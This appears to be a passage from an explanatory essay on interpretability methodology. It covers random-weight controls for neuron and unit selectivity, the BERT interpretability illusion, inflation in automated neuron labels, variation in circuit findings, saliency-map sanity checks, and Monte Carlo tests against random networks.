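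Luo and colleagues also fitted linear decoders, which are probes for numerical quantities, to the views from 30% of the positions. In both trained and random networks, the decoders estimated the camera's location, direction and distance from the nearest wall much better than chance at other positions.

### Architecture or screening

Baek and colleagues take their face-selective units as evidence that a function can arise from architecture alone. They suggest that random connections in a young animal's brain may be enough for a primitive sensitivity to faces, which experience later refines. This would help explain why infant monkeys already have cells broadly tuned to faces. The effect appeared in various random networks, including ones whose weights had between 5% and 200% of the usual spread.

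Luo and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from similar observations. They argue that if networks with no spatial task contain place units, finding such units is weak evidence that a system uses them to navigate. Zhang and Wu attribute the number units to a flawed statistical analysis.

Both readings are consistent with the units having passed the screen. They differ on why the units passed and whether the units matter to anything the network could do.

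### How many units would pass by chance

A unit that responds equally to all classes has a 0.0005 chance of passing a two-sided test at 0.001 in the direction of faces. Among 43,264 such units, about 22 would pass by chance, and fewer if the response to faces had to exceed the response to each other class separately. Baek and colleagues found 250 face units, so chance can explain less than a tenth of them.

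A unit that responds to nothing in particular has about a 0.98% chance (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99) of passing the number screen. At that rate, about 370 of 37,632 units would pass, whereas Nasr and colleagues found 3,601. In the random network, 12.8% passed, which is thirteen times the chance rate.

Zhang and Wu nevertheless attribute the result to chance, because 336 images are few compared with the number of units. To support this, they repeated the screen with more images. In the trained network, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2% with 20 images of each combination and to zero with 80. The share also fell rapidly in the random network.

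This result doesn't fit the proposed explanation. If the number units had been noise, about 1% would have passed at every sample size, because the share would depend only on the thresholds.

The screen's second condition explains the fall better. To pass, a unit must show *no* significant effect of the image set, and more images make even slight effects significant. A unit that responds mainly to number but a little to the size of the dots can therefore pass with 336 images and fail with 3,840. If this explanation is right, the units did respond to something related to number, but 336 images were too few to detect their dependence on appearance.

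The stricter test isn't impossible to pass. Zhang and Wu trained another network specifically to report the number of items, and 68.4% of its units passed. With 100 images of each combination, about 60% still did. (Even this network had learned something narrower than number. When the items varied 50% more in size than in training, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%.)

Baek and colleagues used a similar condition to identify units that respond to faces from any angle. A face unit qualified if its responses to ten faces at each of five angles did not differ significantly. A noisy unit can easily meet this condition, so meeting it is weak evidence that the unit's response stays the same across angles.

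### What the images have in common

A unit can pass a selectivity test far more often than chance because the images in a class share some simple visual property. Number is especially hard to isolate because the density and area of the items usually vary with it, as Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*.

Keeping the total area equal doesn't remove every such clue. If *n* round dots have a total area *A*, their outlines have a total length of

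2√(π*nA*)

so sixteen dots have four times as much outline as one dot of the same total area. Outline also grows with number, on average, when dot sizes are random. A unit that adds up the activity of edge detectors could therefore rise with number in both sets without representing number as such.

The untrained units in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero* fit this account. Most responded best to numbers near one end of the range, as they would if their activations rose or fell with some visual quantity. The preferred numbers were more balanced in the trained network and in real neurons.

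Baek and colleagues controlled their images more thoroughly. They matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position, and they tested the face units on scrambled faces and on images that keep a face's texture but not its arrangement. The units responded much more weakly to both than to intact faces. An eye or a patch of skin is therefore not enough to make them respond strongly, but a coarse arrangement of light and dark areas, which is a fairly simple image property, could be.

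Among the units whose preferred images Baek and colleagues reconstructed, 465 were selective for faces and 772 for horns, but only 7 for hands. They also screened for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39. Classes whose images the random network grouped closely together tended to have more selective units, with a correlation of 0.59. They conclude that faces may not be special, and that simple, consistent shapes are more likely to produce selective units.

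Place units may have an even simpler origin. A small camera movement changes the view only slightly, so a unit that responds to a visible feature will usually be active over a connected region. In the public reviews of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, one reviewer suggested that distinctive features on the walls could reveal the camera's position. Another thought that some border units merely respond to a wall seen from a certain angle, whereas many border cells in animals respond regardless of direction.

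### Testing the units on new images

The face units still preferred faces when tested on new images, where an accidental preference should disappear. Baek and colleagues tried four more sets of faces, including 50 they had held back from their own collection and 50 they had generated by computer. In the weakest comparison, a new face produced a stronger response than a non-face image about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the units had no preference.

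The test with scrambled faces is less independent. It used 200 intact faces, and Baek and colleagues had held out only 60 of their 260 faces when selecting the units, so they had probably used at least 140 of the 200 for selection. That overlap can exaggerate the difference between the units' responses to intact and scrambled faces.

To avoid this problem when testing whether the units could detect faces, they trained a classifier on the units' responses to some of the held-out images and tested it on others. The classifier detected faces better from a single face unit's responses than from the same responses shuffled, and it did about as well with 465 face units as with all 43,264 units in the layer.

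Luo and colleagues tested their decoders on new positions, but in the same room. Moving the camera to a different room or changing the walls would test more directly whether a unit tracks position or a particular sight. One reviewer noted that place cells in rodents persist in the dark, where a purely visual network would have no information about position. Luo and colleagues replied that they planned to vary the environment.

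### Removing the units

Selectivity that persists on new images is a real property of a unit, but the network may not have learned it and may not use it. The random AlexNet has no useful output for its face units to contribute to. Only the classifier that Baek and colleagues added afterwards uses them.

Even the face-detection classifier does not need face units. Units selective for hands, horns, flowers or chairs supported face detection about as well, because a weak response to a picture is also informative if the unit responds strongly to something else. Units with no preference for any class did badly, but Baek and colleagues had selected them because their responses did not differ between classes, and a classifier needs those differences.

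Luo and colleagues ranked units by how well they met the criterion for place, direction or border units, then removed more and more of the highest-ranked ones, fitting a new decoder to the remaining units each time. The decoding error barely changed, and removing the same number of units at random gave similar results. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder increased the error more, though decoding was still possible after many had been removed.

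They conclude that spatial cell types are superfluous. The most strongly tuned units are superfluous for decoding from these networks. But most units in VGG-16 had some spatial tuning, so the units left after a removal still had considerable tuning. The removal results also appear to come from trained networks. These results show that information about position is spread over many units, which would also be true in a layer of random features.

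One reviewer objected that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising, and that a test of spatial cognition would have to remove units from a network that navigates. The journal's editors called the findings important but the direct evidence incomplete. Luo and colleagues replied that their networks are not models of the brain but null models that researchers should rule out before crediting a cell type with a special role. The reviewer answered that real cells might still be tuned much more strongly or reliably than the networks' units, so researchers have to compare the two quantitatively.

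Removing units is more informative in a network that learns a task, because its performance can drop. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, a network modelled on the brain's visual system had number units before any training. Learning about number greatly changed what individual units responded to. Removing the original number units showed that they were not critical to the representations the network had learned.

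When Baek and colleagues included faces among AlexNet's training images, the trained networks had fewer face units than the random ones, but the trained networks' face units were more selective for faces and supported better detection. Ranking the networks by their number of face units would therefore have put the random ones higher.

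## Observation of research practice: automated labels and flexible analysis

A researcher can also start from a unit, collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Unlike a screen for faces or numbers, this method lets the researcher choose the concept after seeing the data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied it to the trained BERT with several collections of text. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer was most active on questions about the meaning of songs, and someone who looked only at the Quora data could have labelled it a neuron for song titles.

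In passages from Wikipedia, the same neuron was most active on sentences that report a historical event and begin with its date. In sentences from novels, it was most active when a character took something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. The neuron's label seemed clear within each collection but was different in every one.

### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four collections. BERT adds a special token to each sentence, and researchers often use that token's final vector of 768 numbers as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron and took the ten sentences with the highest values for each neuron in each collection.

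They made two comparisons. One used the ten sentences that scored highest along a random direction (a random weighted sum of the 768 numbers), and the other used ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators looked for a shared property in each set. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-scoring or random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
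|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random sets of sentences, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and those patterns covered about as many of the ten sentences (6.9 on average, against 6.8 for neurons). With so few sets, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points or more. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

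Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest in any direction are often neighbours with something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, which a linear classifier could tell apart, so the furthest sentences in a given direction have a different topic in each collection. Outlying sentences also contribute to the patterns. In the Quora collection, the most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, although the illusion persisted without them.

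The annotators contributed too. The most cautious of the six found 0.56 patterns per set and the most generous found 1.6.

Some neurons did track particular words across different kinds of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent across five bands of a neuron's activation. Within a single collection of text, 23–30% of neuron–token pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs moved in the same direction in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce across all four. A list of ten top sentences is a poor way to find these neurons.

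### Choosing the best of many labels

A person reading ten sentences suggests one or two patterns, but a researcher can have a language model generate any number of them for every unit. Ten candidate labels for each of the 307,200 neurons in the 2019 language model GPT-2 XL would make about three million hypotheses.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to describe neurons that respond to more than one concept, splitting each neuron's label into separate parts. If a neuron really does several things, this is more accurate than a single label, but a description with more parts can also fit more chance patterns. For example, a label that only listed four unrelated words scored 0.92 on one latent in a random transformer.

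Suppose that a pipeline writes *k* labels for a unit, scores each by how many of *n* passages it classifies correctly, and keeps the best. If all the labels are useless, each has an expected accuracy of 0.5, but the winner's expected score is about

0.5 + *z*ₖ × 0.5/√*n*

where *z*ₖ is the expected largest of *k* independent draws from a standard bell curve (1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred). With 20 passages, the best of ten useless labels scores about 67%, and the best of a hundred about 78%. With 200 passages, the best of a hundred scores only about 59%.

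Choosing the best-scoring of several labels also inflates the score when the labels are partly right. If ten labels each have a true accuracy of 70%, the best of them will score about 85% on 20 passages. In practice, candidate labels for the same unit tend to be similar, which makes the inflation smaller. Researchers can remove it by scoring the chosen label again on new passages. If they then pick the best-scoring units as examples for a paper, they are selecting a second time, so they need to score those units again on further new passages.

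Testing a label on new passages doesn't help if they resemble the ones used to write it. Suppose a language model reads neuron 221's top Quora questions and writes the label "questions about the meaning of songs". The label might do well on other Quora questions, but that score wouldn't show that it misses the dates and briefcases that activate the neuron in Wikipedia and novels.

If the inactive passages are ordinary text on random subjects, a label can also score well just by getting the general subject right. This is how a label about body parts could score well for a latent that tracked only the word "hand".

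### Neural Networks Are Already Clean

Many researchers turned from neurons to SAE latents because they believed that most neurons have several unrelated meanings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this belief is largely mistaken. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped establish the view he now rejects. He calls the essay informal and presents it as a working hypothesis.

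Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as a neuron with two unrelated meanings. He looked again at the images that activate it most, asked what single thing they might show, and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

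Cammarata and his colleagues then judged neurons in language models, with help from AI tools. He estimates that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. His estimates for Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main role, allowing for minor related meanings, and about 7% have two related roles. Another 2–4% are still unexplained. He describes the Qwen audit as preliminary.

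In 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, a similar project had succeeded with only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. That figure and the 70% probably measure different things. A post on the Alignment Forum, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, reports that GPT-4 could write short labels that captured more than half of the variance in activity for 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons (1.7%). To meet that standard, a label has to predict a neuron's activity across many tokens. A neuron with one main meaning can still fail, for example because its weaker activations follow no obvious pattern. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, also says that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, although he considers the essay important.

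The sampling error in the new figure is small, about two percentage points for 500 neurons. The result depends much more on what counts as one meaning.

### What counts as one meaning

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related things as it develops. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but a researcher who accepts any chain of related meanings can choose from a very large number of descriptions, and a resourceful one could probably connect many pairs of unrelated topics.

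Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised this kind of objection. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found the work interesting but thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of its examples still looked to him like mixtures, and he did not think the work significantly changed the big picture of interpretability.

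Nanda also doubts that such descriptions can be complete. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. Knowing each neuron's main meaning wouldn't reveal this combination. A successful random control wouldn't settle whether the descriptions are complete, which is a separate question from whether the main meanings are real.

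Some of Cammarata's examples include a test. In one language model, he found a neuron that was mostly active on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and on Bengali text. He suspected that it responded to an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. This is stronger evidence for the label "pr" than if he had invented it to fit everything he had found, because it predicted something he had not yet seen. The V-shape explanation can be tested in the same way, on new pointed and rounded objects that nobody used to come up with it.

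Such tests don't necessarily make the older description false. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Whether this counts as one meaning or two depends partly on how broad a concept the researcher will accept.

### Random directions and untrained models

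The 70% and 90% would be easier to interpret if the same procedure were also run where no single-meaning neurons should exist. Running it on random directions in the same model would show whether neurons have clearer meanings than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Running it on an untrained model would show how much of that clarity comes from training. Neither comparison can replace the other, since a random direction in a trained model still reflects what the model has learned.

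Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, on 10 November. It describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. It includes random-direction baselines and tests written descriptions with methods including detection, simulation and the synthesis of new inputs. Its table of contents lists no experiment on an untrained model, and no result of Cammarata's procedure on one seems to be public, so the outcome of such a test is uncertain.

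The results for BERT don't predict it, because Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the numbers in a layer's final output, while Tigges and colleagues study the hidden units inside a layer, each of which has its own non-linear response. The procedures for finding a meaning also differ greatly.

Cammarata does report one informative contrast between trained networks. Researchers originally found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in versions with the same size and training data but ordinary improvements to the architecture. If the same judges produced both figures with the same tools, this would show that the procedure can fail when a network is hard to interpret. But Cammarata blames weak tools for some of the original difficulty, so better tools may explain part of the difference.

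Shone and Dunlap (2026) later examined how neurons affect a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This does not imply that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in the next.

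One of their examples also shows the limits of labels based on activity. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description, which covers only when it is active, doesn't mention John. A pipeline that scored many such descriptions and kept the best would still only describe when the neuron is active, even if the researcher wanted to know what the neuron contributes.

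In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap use an AI agent or a similarity search to pick neurons for a purpose, such as detecting harmful text, based on the neurons' top passages, automated descriptions and effects on the output. The search covers very many neurons, but it needs no labelled examples of harmful text, so accuracy on labelled text is a separate test of the choice. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search and usually less well than trained classifiers. A neuron can pass this test even if its verbal description is imprecise.

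### Fifteen thousand ways to find a circuit

Analysis choices can change a result even when no language model writes the labels. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for circuits in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing which of two people received an object. Mahale ran every combination of a fixed list of choices, whereas the brain-imaging study let each of its 70 teams choose its own workflow.

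The list had seven kinds of choice: the search method, the activations that replace everything outside the circuit, the altered prompts that supply those activations, the measure of success, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. This gave 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a result.

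A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim of the sort that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The claim stated whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. There were nine possible claims. If *n*_c of the *N* combinations lead to claim *c*, then

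flip rate = 1 − (the sum of *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) over all claims) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

which is the probability that two different combinations lead to different claims.

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposed accepting a claim for filing only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it. Even the most lenient version of this rule required 80% agreement.

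Fixing the measure of success lowered the flip rate more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 59.4%. Fixing the sample of prompts lowered it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so repeating an analysis with new samples would reveal almost none of this variation.

The 73.2% probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits at the small end of the range picked the right answer about 51% of the time, no better than guessing between two names. Few analysts would publish such a circuit as an explanation of the behaviour. But even among circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections, claims differed in 43–57% of pairs of same-size circuits.

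Mahale also checked whether the circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found in Pythia. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but almost all of this agreement was what their overall accuracies would produce by chance. They tended to be right equally often, but on different prompts. This held at every circuit size, so the pattern isn't just a result of including circuits that can't do the task.

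### The random comparison that reversed

Mahale also drew random sets of connections of the same sizes as the discovered circuits and ran the same program on them. The random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, lower than the 73.2% for the discovered circuits. Taken alone, this would suggest that circuit discovery gives less consistent claims than drawing connections at random.

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the order reversed. The flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. These are the results for some of the sizes:

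| Connections in the circuit | Combinations | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 of the model's components, so it always leads to the same claim. This applied to the random versions of nearly half of the combinations' circuits. It made the random circuits look consistent overall, but the consistency came from the program that writes the claims.

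The corrected comparison is also an average, and pairs of ten-connection circuits largely determine it because they make up about half of all the same-size pairs. Discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones up to 200 connections and less consistent from 500 to 2,000. At 5,000 and 10,000 connections, both kinds were perfectly consistent, so the discovered circuits' agreement at those sizes is not strong confirmation.

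Mahale wrote down the analysis plan, the decision thresholds and two alternative abstracts before running the main experiment, so the overall result is unlikely to be a product of flexible analysis. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has planned a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### How often papers report a random baseline

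Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging studies had corrected for multiple comparisons. No one seems to have made a similar count of interpretability papers that use random baselines, so we don't know whether most papers omit them or whether this has changed since Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019.

Well-known examples can't show how often researchers run random controls. Researchers who worry about false explanations are more likely to run these controls and write about them, so papers on the subject would make the controls look more common than they are, while papers that critics single out for lacking a control would make them look rarer.

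A useful count of baselines would start from a random sample of papers and record which baseline each one used. Bolukbasi and colleagues used random directions, Hewitt and Liang random labels, Heap and colleagues random weights, and Mahale random circuits. The count should keep these four separate, because only random weights remove what the network learned in training. It should also record how many units, labels and settings the researchers tried, because even a suitable baseline is too easy to beat if they tried more of them on the trained network than on the random one.

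## Choosing a control and testing against it

Work on saliency maps shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a network's prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the predicted class's score changes as the pixel changes. If a network computed 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ from two pixels, the map would be (3, −2).

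### Randomising the network behind a saliency map

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds of saliency map by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. They randomised Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, in 17 cumulative steps from the output to the input. After each step, they made a new map of the same image and measured how similar it was to the original map. They also randomised each layer separately, leaving the others trained.

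Another experiment trained networks on images of handwritten digits and clothes with shuffled labels, until they got more than 95% of those labels right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its saliency maps look the same as those of a properly trained network, the maps can't explain what the properly trained network learned about digits.

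Gradient maps changed substantially in these tests, as did the coarser maps that GradCAM makes from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when the weights became random. This method discards negative gradient values at every unit that turns negative sums into zero, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

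Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. After several steps of randomisation, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, so someone who looked only at the picture would think that the explanation had survived. But the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, lost all relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains because the image is one of the two factors, so even a random gradient leaves a noisy copy of it.

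### The task, the measure and the order

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. If a trained network and a random one both produce maps that highlight it, the maps are alike because there is nothing else to highlight, so their similarity is weak evidence about the method.

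Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the right map differs from the obvious one. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a certain group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test on such tasks. The evidence is mainly example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to show that the method *can* depend on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

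Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the similarity measure and the order of randomisation in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The measure, called SSIM, compares two maps patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2 × covariance + *C*) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + *C*)

where *C* is a small constant. For two unrelated maps of random noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.05 and a *C* of 0.001, the factor is then 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01, which counts as an excellent result because a low similarity means that the map changed. A method that ignored the network and drew noise would therefore come out near the top. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success in the test.

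Randomising from the output down also leaves the lower layers trained until the end. Suppose one group of units in the last trained layer is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the next layer has random weights. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that when the more active group contributes positively to a unit above it, the less active group contributes more only about 3% of the time. The same parts of the image therefore tend to dominate the output before and after randomisation, and an accurate map should reflect this. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer may hardly alter the output.

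Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by occlusion. Across 1,000 images, they blurred the 30 patches that each map scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, reversing their ranking under randomisation. A map that mostly traces the edges of objects could do well at occlusion for any network that recognises objects, so this result doesn't refute Adebayo and colleagues. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the weights do, but they advise using the randomisation test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

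All three objections apply to the other controls. A sentiment probe has the same problem as the digit pictures, because the words of a review already suggest its sentiment. If noise can get the best score, the score is as useless for evaluating latents as it is for evaluating maps. A network with only some layers randomised still contains whatever the other layers learned.

### What random layers can compute

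A random network has learned nothing, but its layers do compute something, and with suitable inputs the result can be useful. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the random layers of small transformers and trained only the embeddings and the output layer, which turns the last activation vector into a prediction. These are median test accuracies over ten runs, in per cent:

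| Task | Embeddings and output layer trained, width 1,024 | Only the output layer trained, width 1,024 | Embeddings and output layer trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Recalling the value that followed a marker | 100 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100 | 27.3 | 26.6 |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100 | 92.3 | 87.3 |

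With 1,024 numbers per activation vector, the random layers solved every task. Zhong and Andreas attribute this to subspace selection, in which training finds embeddings that confine the activations to a small part of the space where the random layers happen to carry out the right computation. On the recall task, the attention patterns resembled those of fully trained networks, with one head linking each value to its marker and another linking the final marker to its value.

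An investigator who reported this mechanism would be right, even though every weight in the layers is random. The finding wouldn't be a dead-salmon artifact, because training the embeddings made the network use the mechanism. The only mistake would be to say that the layers had learned it.

There are limits to what random layers can contribute. When the task was to memorise arbitrary associations, training only the embeddings reached 4.5% accuracy, while training the whole model reached 80.5%. Random layers could also imitate another small transformer well only if that transformer's activation vectors had very few dimensions.

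*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that even with random embeddings, a suitable prompt can make a transformer reconstruct a standard statistical estimator. The estimator makes a prediction for a new example by averaging known examples, weighted by their similarity to the new one.

Random weights guarantee the absence of a mechanism only if nothing has been fitted to them. Méloux and colleagues randomised Pythia's layers but kept its trained embeddings. These embeddings carried relations between words, but they had been trained with the original layers and were not adapted to the random layers. Retraining them to suit the random layers would have made the control invalid.

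The column for training only the output layer also helps in choosing tasks, because an output layer trained on frozen activations is much like a linear probe. That layer scored 0.4% on modular addition, where guessing would give 0.5%, and 92.3% on parentheses. A probe with 92.3% accuracy on parentheses in a trained transformer would therefore be poor evidence that training had taught the transformer to match brackets.

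### What each control keeps

A null model is a comparison system that keeps chosen properties of the original but lacks the mechanism claimed. Méloux and colleagues list several kinds and ask researchers to report which one they used, because each answers a different question:

| Control | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random, with their original mean and spread | Architecture, input and typical size of the weights | Does the finding require any training? |
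| Random layers, trained embeddings | The above, and learned relations between words | Did the layers learn something that the embeddings lack? |
| One block of layers random | Everything learned elsewhere | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotated activations | All distances and angles between activation vectors | Are individual units special, or would any directions do? |
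| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Could the method fit labels that have no meaning? |
| Early checkpoint | Whatever the network learned by then | Did the finding appear later in training? |

A control that randomizes only part of a model can be a stricter test of learning than one that randomizes all of it. If Pythia's layers locate cities better than a fully random network does, the trained embeddings might account for the whole difference. Keeping those embeddings in the control and randomizing the other weights rules that out. But a researcher who claims that the whole model has learned geography should count what the embeddings learned, and so needs the fully random control.

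Matching the mean and spread of the weights, as Heap and colleagues did, helps prevent a difference in scale from being mistaken for learned structure. If activations grow during training, a screen that counts units with an activation above 5 might find more of them in the trained network only because its activations are larger overall. Matched weights don't guarantee matched activations in every layer, so comparing the typical length of the activation vectors is also useful.

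Rotation mixes the units of a layer without losing any information. Suppose a layer has two independent, equally variable units, one that tracks sentiment perfectly and one unrelated to it. Rotating by 45 degrees produces two equal mixtures of the old units, each with a correlation of about 0.71 with sentiment. In a layer of 768 such units, with only one tracking sentiment, a random rotation would spread that unit's signal across all the new ones, and the highest correlation would typically be about 0.12. If a search for single units does as well after rotation as before, the original units aren't special.

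But rotation is no test of a linear probe. If *Q* is the rotation, *w* the probe's weights and *h* an activation vector, then

(*Qw*) · (*Qh*) = *w* · *h*

so a probe with rotated weights makes exactly the same predictions as before. The same goes for an SAE, whose directions can turn along with the activations. A researcher who used rotation as the control for either would get two nearly identical scores, and could wrongly conclude that the finding was an artifact.

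An early checkpoint can be a poor control because the network may already have learned the mechanism. If a probe does equally well on an early checkpoint and on the final network, the network may have learned the concept early, or the probe may be picking it up from the text itself. Testing the probe on the initial random weights as well would separate these two cases.

### Ranking the trained network among random ones

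Once researchers have chosen a control, they need to decide how much better the trained network must do. Méloux and colleagues recommend a Monte Carlo test. The investigator runs the full analysis on the trained network and on *B* random ones, gives each result a score *T*, such as probe accuracy, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks with *T* at least as high as the trained network's) / (*B* + 1)

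Suppose a probe scores 78% on the trained network. If the best of 20 random networks scores 77%, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. If one of them scores 79%, *p* is 2/21, or 0.095.

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained network as one of the draws. If it were no different from the random networks, its score would be equally likely to take any of the *B* + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first with a probability of at most 1/(*B* + 1). This holds for any *B* and any distribution of scores, normal or not.

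The test is valid with a small *B*, but even one chance match can prevent a significant result. With 20 random networks, *p* stays above 0.05 if just one of them matches the trained network. With 100, four can match it and *p* is still 5/101, just under 0.05.

Testing a trained network against networks with fully random weights limits the rate of dead-salmon artifacts to a level chosen in advance, which is also the most a statistical correction could do for the salmon scan. At the 5% level, a new random network tested in place of the trained one would still pass about one time in twenty. Méloux and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that no such artifacts can remain.

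A low *p* means the trained network is unlikely to be just another draw from the random ones. It doesn't show what makes the network different. If the weights grew during training and the control doesn't account for this, their size may be the whole difference. A low *p* also doesn't show that the difference is large, so researchers should report the gain over the average random network alongside *p*.

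### Twelve layers and twenty networks

Most investigators test more than one layer. With 12 layers, the Bonferroni correction requires a *p* of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, for each layer. Since *p* can't be lower than 1/(*B* + 1) with *B* random networks, this takes at least 239 of them, even if the trained network scores far higher than them all.

There is a cheaper way, which is to compare like with like. An investigator who looks for the best of 12 layers in the trained network can look for the best of 12 in each random network too. A layer then counts as a finding only if few random networks have *any* layer that scores as high. With invented scores and *B* = 20, the results might be:

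| Layer of the trained network | Score | Random networks whose best layer scores at least as high | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 20 | 1 |
| 8 | 79% | 1 | 0.095 |
| 12 | 83% | 0 | 0.048 |

Layer 12 passes at the 5% level with 20 random networks instead of 239, with no further correction. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, the probability of any of its layers passing would be at most 5%. The method also accounts for similarity between layers, because each maximum is taken over the layers of one network. If the layers are nearly identical, the maximum is barely higher than a single layer's score, so the threshold stays low.

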